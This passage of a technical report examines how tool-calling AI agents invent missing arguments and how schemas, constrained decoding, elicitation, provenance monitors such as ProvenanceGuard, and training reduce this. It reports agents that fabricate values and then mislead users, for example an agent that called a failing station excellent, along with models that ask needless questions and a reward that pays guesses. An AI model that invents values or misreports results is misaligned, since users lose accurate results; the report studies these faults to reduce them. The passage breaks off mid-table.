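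The researchers tried three other models, but not with the status line, so the evidence that it works comes only from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Every tool result was also unusable, so a model could have scored perfectly by always writing FAILED. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the line would make a model reject a good result, and the main test of Ask-when-Needed has a similar gap.

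### From missing results to missing arguments

Naming an alternative also applies to missing arguments. A rule such as "never guess" forbids guessing without giving the model something else to do. For the alarm, a developer could require the model to write a status line before every call, either "arguments: COMPLETE" or "arguments: MISSING" with the names of the missing parameters, and to ask the user whenever it writes MISSING. The harness could then block any call that follows MISSING or has no status line.

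Nobody appears to have tested this wording, but some evidence supports the approach. Gu and colleagues had success training models to judge whether a question was answerable before solving it. The call with "your_username" and "NotSet" also suggests the approach might help. The schema let the model leave the booking status open with "NotSet", and it did. There was no such option for the user name, so the model filled in a placeholder. A single call proves little, though, and "NotSet" might be a real booking status rather than a sign that the user gave none.

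The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Sethi and colleagues' model was given a tool result, often with a visible defect such as a redacted placeholder. A missing alarm time has no visible marker, so the model has to detect it by comparing the request with the schema. If it fails to, it will write COMPLETE and then "07:00", and the status line will make the guess look checked.

Under the standard prompt, no responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error. Such errors are harder to produce for missing arguments. If the model leaves "time" empty, ordinary software can reject the call and report which value is missing, but an invented "07:00" causes no error.

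The model can honestly report a failed tool and stop, but when an argument is missing it must also ask the right question and make good use of the reply. In NoisyToolBench, GPT-4o often failed to make good use of the reply. The status line must also come before the call opens, so it can't work as ordinary text in a harness that forces a call. In such a harness, the developer would have to make the status the tool's first parameter and have the harness stop any call in which the model marks a value as missing.

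## Restricting the values a model may enter: a factory analytics agent

Under any prompt, the model still chooses which value to write, but software can narrow that choice. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory's production by querying a database. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and its twelve tools accepted any text as an identifier.

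A user asked for trends in non-conformance reports (records of failed inspections) at the bonding station. The database listed that station as S4, the fourth of six on the line. The agent searched for "BOND-1", which did not exist, and the query returned zero rows. The agent concluded that there had been no failures and reported that bonding quality was excellent. In fact, the bonding station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

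Unlike the alarm request, this one was complete, because the user had named the station. The agent lacked only the database's code for it. "BOND-1" was still invented, because nothing in the context supported it. Asking the user might not have helped, since someone who says "the bonding station" may not know its code, but giving the agent a list of stations would have helped.

### An experiment with 72 questions

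Chethan then tested such lists in a controlled experiment with six simulated businesses: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and drink, and warehousing. Each business had one question for each of the twelve tools, 72 in all. The questions used everyday names, such as "the bonding station", and none was deliberately ambiguous.

Qwen3-32B received every question under two conditions. In one, it could enter any text as the identifier. In the other, it had to choose from a list of valid identifiers, with information about what each one meant.

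| Outcome | Any text allowed | Listed identifiers only |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 31 (43%) | 0 |
| Valid query with an empty result | 27 (38%) | 0 |
| Correct result | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

The invented values, such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" in the pharmaceutical plant, sounded right for the industry. Their share ranged from 33% in the warehouse to 50% in the pharmaceutical and food plants.

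The paper is inconsistent about the 27 empty results. Its table counts them separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but the text says that 27 of those 31 identifiers produced the empty results and the other four caused database errors. The text also says that the model matched a real identifier in only 14 cases, which would make 58 of the 72 identifiers (81%) wrong, so the 43% may be too low.

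The second column shows zero because the software rejected any identifier that was not on the list. The model's choice of the right identifier all 72 times is more informative, but five of the businesses had only six stations, and the sixth had 14. The information attached to the list probably mattered too. A model that sees only the codes S1 to S6 can't tell which one is the bonding station, so it might choose a real but wrong one. Chethan expects that a list alone would prevent most invented identifiers, but did not test this separately.

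The experiment used one model and simulated data, and the same team wrote the simulations and the lists. Chethan did the research as part of a job at Siemens Digital Industries Software, which belongs to a company that sells factory software. According to the paper, the employer had no role in the study's design or analysis.

### Form, existence and origin

Software can check an argument in three ways. A form check tests whether the call includes every parameter the schema requires and whether each value has the right type and format. An existence check looks the value up in a list or database. An origin check looks for support for the value in what the user said, the rest of the context or an earlier tool result.

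| Argument | Form | Existence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time "sevenish" | Fails, because it is not in the form HH:MM | Not reached | Not reached |
| Station "BOND-1" | Passes if the schema allows any text | Fails, because there is no such station | Not reached |
| Time "07:00", when the user gave no time | Passes | Passes, because it is a real time of day | Fails, because nothing supports it |
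| Time "06:15", after the user said "quarter past six" | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only the origin check catches the invented alarm time. An existence check works for station codes because most strings that look like a code don't belong to any station. But every value from 00:00 to 23:59 is a real time, so the check can never reject one. Amounts, most dates and short codes have the same problem. For example, a guess of "S3" would also pass.

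Form checks are the easiest to automate. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for refining tool calls, uses fixed rules to check types, ranges, formats and missing arguments, and detected every syntactic error in its tests. It uses a language model to check requirements that appear only in a tool's description, such as the need for a stock symbol like "AAPL" instead of a company name. The model found 60% to 70% of these errors.

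### How constrained decoding fills a required slot

A form check rejects a bad call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method:

1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which messages are valid.
2. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
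3. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows at that point and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain, and the process repeats until the message is complete.

Suppose a model has opened a call to set an alarm, and the schema requires a time in the form HH:MM. After the opening quotation mark, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to closing the quotation mark at once, 0.2 to starting the word "unknown", and 0.2 to the digits 0, 1 and 2 combined. The grammar allows only the digits, so the software discards the other 0.8. If p is a token's original probability and M is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the token's new probability is

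p / M

Here M is 0.2, so each digit becomes five times as likely. The model also can't close the call without a time, because "time" is required. The finished call contains "07:00" and doesn't show that the model had given a higher probability to leaving the slot empty.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls M the "feasible mass" and shows that it determines how much the constraint distorts the model's output. Often M will be close to 1 and the constraint will change little, because a model that has started the call would have written a time anyway. The constraint does the most harm when the model would otherwise have left the value out.

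The method works very well for errors of form. On OpenAI's own test of following complex schemas, a version of GPT-4o scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of valid outputs from a small Llama model rose from 78.6% to 100%, but there were still errors of meaning, such as leaving out a call the task needed.

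Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that it matched or beat ordinary generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same. That finding doesn't settle the alarm case, where the problem is the format, which has no valid way to express "the user didn't say".

### Letting the model leave a value out

The obvious remedy is to change the format. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving 13 models questions they could not answer. In one set, the models had to describe how people were reacting to social media posts. They saw each post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply.

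They answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers that described reactions the model could not have seen. Most figures come from 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
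| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The results for GPT-5.5 strongly support this, but most of the open models invented reactions nearly as often in prose, so the form can't explain much of their behavior. The required fields had the opposite effect on Haiku, which refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. A program that expects a completed form would treat this reply as a crash. But in a tool-calling conversation, a model also replies in prose when it asks the user a question, and constrained decoding prevents it from doing so.

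The way out helped GPT-5.5 most, and Opus usually took it too. It did little for most of the other models, even when constrained decoding guaranteed that they could choose it. In about 200 trials under that condition, five open models never used it for the three fields describing the reaction, and used it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. Usman gave GPT-5.5 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When it had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it invented one in all 20 trials. When it had to supply a quotation as free text, it never invented one and wrote that no quote was available. A fixed list solved the problem in the factory, but it causes errors if the right answer isn't on it. If a user asks about a painting station and the line has none, a model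 that must choose from S1 to S6 can only name a wrong station, which then passes the existence check.

Required fields can also make a written rule ineffective. An instruction not to infer people's sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4% when models wrote prose, but with required fields it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. That comparison used only ten trials per model. The models Usman tested were also filling in forms with nobody to ask, so the percentages may not apply to tool calls.

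To give the alarm tool a way out, a developer could define the time like this:

```
"time": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "24-hour clock, HH:MM. Use null if the user gave no time."
}
```

A reply in the forum thread *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema* recommends this workaround for OpenAI's strict mode, but it may not always work. In *Can't emulate optional properties with Structured Outputs*, a developer reports that GPT-4o returned null for a temperature unit only when strict mode was off.

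dottxt's *Optional Fields*, documentation for constrained-decoding software, warns that if every field is optional, other programs can't rely on any of them. It recommends requiring only the fields that the application can't work without. An alarm can't work without a time, but users can easily forget to give one. The developer can let the model write null for the time and have the harness stop any call that contains null and ask the user for the time.

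A separate tool for asking, such as "clarify_request" or "ask_user", is especially useful in a harness that accepts only tool calls, because it lets the model ask a question by making a valid call.

### Errors, defaults and fallbacks on the server

If a model leaves a value out, the tool can reject the call, fill in a default or look the value up. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (Shanto and Ramanan, 2026) compared these options in a system for checking analyses of clinical data. Users could ask in plain language for a zero-knowledge proof, which verifies a computation without revealing the data behind it. The system had a separate server for each of three statistical analyses, so its tools needed the type of proof.

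The status tool had a default type. Across four models, 267 status queries about existing jobs went to the wrong server because the model had left the type out. In 252 of them, the model stopped after one failed call, and in 102 of those it told the user that the job did not exist.

The verification tool had no default and returned the error "proof_type is required" when the argument was missing. Qwen3-32B called it 24 times and received this error ten times, and in four of those cases it then looked up the correct type and completed the verification. None of the 24 calls went to the wrong server. Shanto and Ramanan conclude that a plausible default can be more hazardous than none. However, four recoveries by one model are little evidence that an error message will usually lead a model to correct its call.

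The wording of the error should depend on who has the answer. In Chethan's system, the software rejects "BOND-1" and returns a list of valid stations, from which the agent can pick S4. But only the user knows the alarm time, and a list of valid times would encourage another guess, so the alarm tool's error message should state that the time is missing and that the model must ask the user.

Shanto and Ramanan also had the server default to the user's most recent job when a call left out the job number. This worked when a model called the tool without the number, as Qwen3-32B did in 76 of 86 status calls. But when users asked to download a proof, Mistral Small asked them for the job number in all ten cases instead of calling the tool, so the server couldn't apply the default. Qwen2.5-72B did this too. These questions were unnecessary because the server already had the number.

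Llama 3 8B, by contrast, made the call but invented the job number "12345". All 75 such downloads failed because the fallback replaced only missing numbers. This kind of fallback works only if the model makes the call and leaves the argument empty.

### Elicitation: letting the tool ask the user

If only the user knows the value, the server can ask for it through a feature called elicitation. It belongs to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the current procedure, which for the alarm would run as follows:

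1. The model calls the alarm tool without a time, and the harness sends the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs input, with a message such as "What time should the alarm ring?" and a small schema for the answer.
3. The harness shows the user a form, which the user can submit, decline or close.
4. If the user submits a time, the harness repeats the call with the answer attached, and the server sets the alarm.

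The time goes from the user to the server without the model writing it, so the procedure guarantees that the value came from the user. Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the July 2026 version lists a missing parameter as one use for the feature. For passwords and payment details, the server must send the user to a web page instead of a form.

Elicitation works only if the harness supports it. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* guide for Python developers shows a restaurant booking that fails completely because the harness has no way to ask the user, and advises developers to plan for this. An alarm tool could instead return an error with an instruction for the model to ask the user in the conversation.

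The feature also works only if the model calls a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a rule that lets a server question the user only while it is processing a request, so that forms never appear unexpectedly. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, lets the agent send the user a form. This requires no tool call, but the agent has to detect that something is missing.

Neither standard helps if the model has already written "07:00", because the server then receives a complete call. The developer can prevent this by removing the time from the schema given to the model. In the Python library, a separate function can then supply the time, asking the user if necessary. If the function always asks, users will see the form even after saying "wake me at 06:15".

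For the alarm, that nuisance may be worth it. By the earlier figures, a question takes half a minute and a guess wastes 36 minutes on average. If the model would otherwise guess whenever the alarm time is missing, always asking saves time overall as long as more than one request in 72 omits it. The server could also put the model's "07:00" in the form as a suggestion for the user to confirm. That would be quicker, but some users would accept it without reading it.

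### Checking where a value came from

An origin check can work without a form, but it needs a rule for what counts as support for a value. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, requires a reviewing model to reject any value that doesn't appear word for word in an allowed source, however obvious the value seems. This rule would catch the invented "07:00", but it would also reject "06:15" if the user had said "quarter past six".

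*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a system, ProvenanceGuard, that allows values that follow from the context. If a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, it allows a payment of $1,700. It also exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, so it would check where the alarm's time came from but probably not where its label did.

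ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check calls that change something, such as those that send money, before they run. It checks that the tool suits the task, then that each value has support, and finally whether the request would support a different action equally well. The model doing the last check isn't given the proposed call, so it can't simply rationalize it.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model directly whether an action departed from what the user wanted. On 148 faulty runs from a benchmark in which agents often act without necessary information, asking directly missed 44.3% and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%, averaged over 11 models. On 62 faulty runs from another benchmark, WorkBench, asking directly missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%.

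ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of 326 successful WorkBench runs, compared with 31.2% for the direct question. At these rates, it would stop about 50 of the faulty runs and 42 of the successful ones, so nearly half of its interruptions would be in successful runs. Some of those interruptions could still be justified, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what a vague request meant.

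Models that check arguments also make mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that seven judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the dialogue, even though the schema they were given stated the default. For example, if the alarm tool's description said to use 07:00 when the user gives no time, a judge might wrongly reject 07:00.

Showing a judge more evidence can also make its decisions worse. When Ma and colleagues added passages from the history that contained the proposed value, three of four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values.

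Ma and colleagues had more success when a separate model read the whole history without seeing the proposed value and wrote down what the value should be and where it came from. With this note, judges ranked correct values above wrong ones at least 98% of the time in a test where they had previously done no better than chance. For "Set an alarm to wake me up", the separate model should report that the history contains no time. But every argument in these benchmarks had a correct value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would report the missing time or invent "07:00".

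## Using the tool's schema to decide which question to ask

A tool's schema can help an agent before it has any argument values to check. The schema lists what the tool needs and often which values it accepts, so software can work out what a request leaves open and which question would resolve the most uncertainty. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) built SAGE-Agent on this idea in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. They reported the same main results in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

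One of the paper's examples is a phone assistant whose contact list has two people named Alex and two numbers for Maya. "Call Alex from work" needs no question, because only one Alex has a work number. If the user asks to text Maya, the assistant should ask which number to use, because either could be right. An agent that considers only the wording of the request may ask which Alex the user means but guess Maya's number.

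### Turning a schema into probabilities

SAGE-Agent first has a language model draft one or more candidate calls. For each parameter, the model either writes a value or marks it as unknown. Software then assigns the parameter a certainty:

- 1 if the model wrote a value
- 1/n if the value is unknown and there are n possibilities
- 0.0001 if the value is unknown and the possibilities are unlimited, as with free text

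Multiplying these numbers gives the certainty of the whole call. If it is high enough, the agent runs the call. Otherwise the model writes several possible questions, the software scores them, and the agent asks the one with the highest score. The answer rules out some values, and the process repeats.

### What an answer is worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average improvement in a decision from learning something for certain before making it. The idea comes from the decision theory of the 1960s and also underlies the ask-or-act rule of Dong and colleagues. Suri and colleagues calculate it separately for each possible question q:

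EVPI(q) = E[max π after the answer] − max π now

Here π is the probability that a candidate call is the one the user wants, and "max" picks the most probable call. E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the alarm tool also has a parameter for the sound (chime, radio or birdsong) and one for repetition (once or daily). The user says "Set an alarm for 06:15" and mentions neither. That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 possible calls, each with a probability of 1/6.

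| Question | Possible calls after the answer | Chance that the best guess is right | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1/6 | – |
| Which sound? | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 |
| Once or daily? | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 |

The question about the sound is better because its answer rules out four of the six possible calls, while the answer to the other question rules out only three. When all values are equally likely, the best question is always the one about the parameter with the most values.

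Most users would probably rather be asked about the repetition than the sound. The wrong sound is a small annoyance, but a daily alarm set by mistake will wake them on Saturday. The formula leaves out this difference because it scores every correct call as 1 and every wrong call as 0. Suppose a wrong sound wastes 1 minute of the user's time and a wrong repetition wastes 30. Guessing the sound then has an expected loss of 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 minutes, and guessing the repetition has an expected loss of 1/2 × 30 = 15 minutes. Dong and colleagues' rule does account for how bad each mistake would be.

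### Repeated questions and when to stop

To avoid pestering the user, SAGE-Agent subtracts a charge for going back to the same parameter:

score(q) = EVPI(q) − λ × (number of times the agent has already asked about the parameters in q)

In the main experiments, λ was 0.5. The agent stops asking questions when the best score falls below α × max π (with α = 0.1) or when it reaches the question limit. It then runs the most probable call.

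In the alarm example, suppose the user answers the question about the sound with "something gentle", which rules out the radio. Four calls remain, each with a probability of 1/4. Either question would now add 1/4, but a second question about the sound has a penalty of 1/2, so the agent asks about repetition. The user says "once", which leaves two calls at 1/2 each. Asking about the sound again would add 1/2 and have a penalty of 1/2. The resulting score of 0 is below the threshold of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the agent picks the chime or the birdsong at random.

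That is sensible for an alarm sound, but if the parameter were the bank account for a payment, the same calculation would make the agent pick one of two accounts at random.

The first question about any parameter, even a trivial one, carries no penalty. At the start, a single question about both sound and repetition would score 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, higher than a question about either alone. The formula therefore favors questions that cover several things at once, and the number of questions understates how much the user has to answer.

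### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, which has 92 tools for editing documents, controlling a car, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. Some requests are complete, some are ambiguous, and some are impossible, such as deleting a page beyond the end of a document. The paper gives a total of 716 tasks, but its three categories add up to 652.

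To make many of the ambiguous requests, the researchers removed up to three arguments from a working call and had GPT-4o write requests that left them out. A person then chose the best of five versions. During the test, a language model played the user, answering questions and making follow-up requests.

The researchers compared SAGE-Agent with four other methods. The simplest was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, to which they added a tool for asking questions. ProCOT prompts the model to look for ambiguities before it acts. Domain-aware ReAct adds information from the schema to the prompt. Active Task Disambiguation generates possible solutions and looks for the question that best separates them. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. A call counts as correct only if its arguments match the reference.

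| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per task | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Domain-aware ReAct | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

The paper's headline gain of "7–39%" on ambiguous tasks is relative. SAGE-Agent led by 4.0 to 16.9 percentage points. Adding schema information to the prompt raised ReAct's result by 12.8 points, about three quarters of SAGE-Agent's gain over ReAct. The remaining 4 points could be partly due to chance, because that difference is less than two standard errors if the paper's ± figures are standard deviations across the 213 ambiguous tasks.

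The drop in questions is much clearer. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent asked 46% fewer questions than Domain-aware ReAct. The penalty for repeated questions explains part of the drop. Raising its weight, λ, from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18% on a sample of ambiguous tasks and changed the other measures by less than 3%.

The gains were more modest with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. SAGE-Agent got 54.6% of calls right on ambiguous requests, compared with 52.5% for ProCOT. It asked 1.41 questions per task, compared with 1.78 for ReAct.

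SAGE-Agent asked roughly one question per task even when the initial request was complete, only slightly fewer than when it was ambiguous. Some of these questions may have concerned the follow-up requests, but the method seems better at avoiding extra questions than at recognizing when it needs none.

The simulated user also made the test easier than real use. It received the correct values for the current request, along with instructions to answer concisely and stick to the question. Real users may instead give a vague answer such as "something gentle", forget a detail or lose patience. The benchmark compares calls with a reference, so a lucky guess also counts as correct. Such guesses were common in *EgoUseBench* (2026), where agents choose items on websites using video from the user's point of view. In 69 of 78 successful runs, the agent chose the right item even though the request could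 still have meant a different one.

### The same measure as a training reward

Suri and colleagues also used their certainty measure in reinforcement learning. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on examples from When2Call, which tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly.

The ordinary reward was up to 2 points for the right kind of action, plus smaller amounts for the format and for the right tool and arguments. The new version multiplied the 2 points by a weight. For a tool call, the weight was the certainty of the call. For a question, the model also had to draft its intended call, and the weight was 1 minus the certainty of that draft.

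Suppose the right action is to ask for the alarm time. If the model asks and marks the time as unknown in its draft, the weight is 0.9999 and the model gets nearly all of the 2 points. If it asks but writes "07:00" in the draft, the weight is 0 and it gets none. The reward teaches the model both to ask for the missing value and to mark it as unknown.

When the right action is a call, however, the incentive is reversed. A call with an unlimited parameter marked as unknown earns almost none of the 2 points, but a call with an invented value earns them all. If the invented value is wrong, the call loses only a quarter of a point, the same as for marking the parameter unknown.

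| Model | Accuracy before training | After training with the ordinary reward | After training with the weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last columns, but the weighting can explain only the improvement over the ordinary reward, which is 10 points for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. The figures come from the best of three training runs and apply when the model writes its own response. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to ready-made responses, the weighted reward did about 2 points worse than the ordinary one for both models. The training may therefore have changed what the models write more than how they rank alternatives.

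### Where the probabilities go wrong

SAGE-Agent's most serious weakness is that it gives any value the model fills in a certainty of 1, wherever the value came from. If the model's only draft contains "07:00", the call also has a certainty of 1, so the agent runs it without considering a question. The method can choose a good question about a missing value only if the model has already marked that value as unknown. Checking the origin of every drafted value would help, because software could then change unsupported values to unknown before calculating the scores.

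Parameters with unlimited possible values cause another problem. Suppose the user has given the alarm time, and the model marks both the on-screen label and the repetition as unknown. The label can be any text, so its certainty is 0.0001, while the repetition's is 1/2. Asking about the label raises the certainty of the call from 0.00005 to 0.5, but asking about the repetition raises it only to 0.0001. The agent therefore asks about the label first, although the user probably doesn't care about it. The formula also treats required and optional parameters the same way.

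Counting possible values also ignores what people usually want. If nine in ten users who give only a time want the alarm to ring once, guessing "once" is right 90% of the time, and asking raises the chance of being right by 0.1. SAGE-Agent assumes equal odds, so it calculates a gain of 0.5. For the training experiment, the counts were themselves estimates by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also classified each parameter.

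Developers could use the model's own probabilities instead, but those need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the values given a probability of 0.8 should be right. A model that gives 0.999 to correct alarm times and 0.995 to wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but it would never ask about the alarm time, because both probabilities are above the threshold of about 0.99. The ranking score that Yu and colleagues reported for token probabilities is therefore little evidence of whether those probabilities were calibrated.

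Asking the model how sure it is has a similar drawback. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer is also generated text. A model learns how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it, and common ways of asking produce systematic overconfidence.

Dong and colleagues, whose method relies on such stated probabilities, found them reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes mattered more. Their rule also produced too many questions when the penalty for each was high. With 0.2 points deducted per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 in the guessing game, although it would have scored 0 by asking nothing. The model's estimates of how much the answers would help may have been too high, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

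### Tests by other researchers

SAGE-Agent did less well in other researchers' tests. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline with two Qwen3 models. Accuracy on When2Call rose from 69.4% to 73.4% for the 4B model and from 45.2% to 71.9% for the 8B model. But on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of longer tasks with a simulated user, overall scores barely changed. Scores in the scenarios with insufficient information fell from 90.8 to 71.1 for the 4B model and from 94.9 to 83.5 for the 8B model. This may be because SAGE-Agent runs its best guess when it stops asking, even if the right response is to do nothing.

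Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested the wider decision of whether to act or hold back. They saved the state of ToolSandbox at 1,036 points and, from each one, tried every available kind of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then let the agent finish the task on its own. Each outcome earned points for success and lost points for interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions. This let them compare asking with the alternatives in the same situation, which ordinary logs don't allow.

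Liu and colleagues used these results to train SURE-Act, a small model that chooses what kind of action the agent takes. In full runs, it scored 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than a decision rule adapted from SAGE-Agent. The adapted rule overrode the agent at every step, mostly to ask questions, and made the runs longer and more expensive. In a separate run, SURE-Act scored only about 0.03 higher than the unmodified agent, so the adapted rule apparently made the agent worse. The researchers stress that they tested one rule within their own framework, not SAGE-Agent as a whole, so the result is weak evidence against the full system.

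They compared several ways of choosing an action with the best single action for each set of tasks, picked in hindsight. Perfect choices would have raised the average score by 0.111 over that baseline. Choosing by the model's stated confidence lowered the score by 0.011, and choosing by the uncertainty in its tokens lowered it by 0.009. Combining stated confidence with the costs of the actions raised it by 0.002, about 2% of the possible improvement.

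SURE-Act doesn't solve the problem of missing arguments either. It chose to ask in 0.36% of decisions, and 45% of its shortfall from perfect choices came at points where asking was best. Liu and colleagues also compared 24 pairs of cases. In one case of each pair, the agent could look up a missing fact in the environment, and in the other, only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred looking it up in both.

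## Training models to ask by example and by preference: When2Call

Training can make a model ask without a prompt to remind it. When2Call, by Ross and colleagues at Harvard and Nvidia, compared two ways of training a model to ask. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates good replies, and in preference training it also sees worse ones. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion weights (8B) invented 27% of missing values, down from 69%, but it also began to hesitate over complete requests.

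### Four ready-made replies

Each benchmark item has a user request, usually one or more tools, and four ready-made replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a question asking for more information, and a statement that the assistant can't do what the user wants. Every request needs a tool, for example because it concerns live prices or a private database, so a direct answer is always made up.

The test requests come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, and the training requests from APIGen, a synthetic dataset. Ross and colleagues made each missing-value item as follows:

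1. They took a complete request and the correct call for it.
2. They picked one of the tool's required parameters.
3. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrote the request without that value, and without giveaways such as "a specific date".
4. The same model wrote the question that the assistant should ask.

When2Call used only tools with at least two required parameters, to avoid requests that give almost no information, such as "What is the current stock price?" The alarm tool has one required parameter, so "Set an alarm to wake me up" would not have qualified. The benchmark therefore tests the case deepinderdeol found harder, where the user supplies some but not all of the values.

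When2Call scores a model by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four replies, adjusted for their length. Because the model doesn't write a reply or get an answer to a follow-up question, the test can't show whether the model would use that answer correctly.

### What tool-calling datasets contain

Ross and colleagues found that public training sets contain many examples of calling a tool but far fewer of responding in any other way when tools are available. Of the popular sets they examined, only Glaive's covered missing information or missing tools.

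*When2Call* lists APIGen among the sets without such cases, which is true of its main data. However, *APIGen* (2024) also describes 8,000 extra examples that its researchers made by removing tools or required parameters, to train their own models. Those examples taught models to recognize when the tools don't suit a request, which is different from asking the user for a value.

Larger datasets have not necessarily corrected the imbalance. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, more than any earlier collection. In every pair, the preferred reply is a call, and the rejected reply is a small model's output that differs from that call, sometimes because the small model made no call. Such pairs can teach a model to write better calls, but not that a question is sometimes the better reply. The dataset also has no examples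 with irrelevant tools, and Pötzsch and colleagues report that a model trained on it favored calling over abstaining.

### Examples compared with preferences

Ross and colleagues trained two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, in three ways. The first version of each model had ordinary tool training on existing public datasets. The second added When2Call examples to that mix, with the correct reply as the target. The third started from the first version and added preference training on When2Call.

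For the alarm, an example would show the model the question "What time should I set it for?" A preference pair would show the same question together with a worse reply, perhaps a call containing "07:00". In direct preference optimization, the most common method of this kind, training increases the margin

log(p(question) / p₀(question)) − log(p(call) / p₀(call))

where p is the probability the model now gives a reply and p₀ the probability it gave before. The margin grows if the question becomes more likely or if the call becomes less likely. Ross and colleagues used a related method.

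| Model and training | When2Call score (F1) | Ordinary calls correct | Irrelevant tools left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 29.7 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with examples | 48.1 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, with preferences | 51.0 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary | 31.9 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, with examples | 49.4 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, with preferences | 52.4 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

A model gets a higher F1 score by choosing each kind of reply when that kind is right and avoiding it when it is wrong. The other two columns come from BFCL, where the model writes its own reply.

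Training on examples raised the When2Call score by about 18 points but lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary calls by around 5 or 6 points. Ross and colleagues say the 4B model became a little too conservative, even though they had kept two examples of calling for every example of asking or declining. A cruder method, attaching random tools to unrelated questions, had the same side effect. Preference training restored the 8B model's accuracy on ordinary calls and about a third of what the 4B model had lost.

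The experiment can't show that the preference method itself was responsible, because the preference data contained a larger share of requests that needed a call. The data also included pairs of a correct call and a call with a missing or wrong argument, which would help a model make ordinary calls regardless of what they taught it about asking.

### How often the model invented the missing value

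The overall score mixes missing values with requests that no available tool can serve. The benchmark's "tool hallucination" rate concerns invented tools, not invented values. The figures for missing values are in the paper's appendix, and only for the 8B model. They cover 1,062 requests with a missing value and 1,295 complete ones:

| Training of the 8B model | Value missing: asked | Value missing: called anyway | Complete: called | Complete: asked |
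|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 288 (27%) | 738 (69%) | 1,261 (97%) | 20 (2%) |
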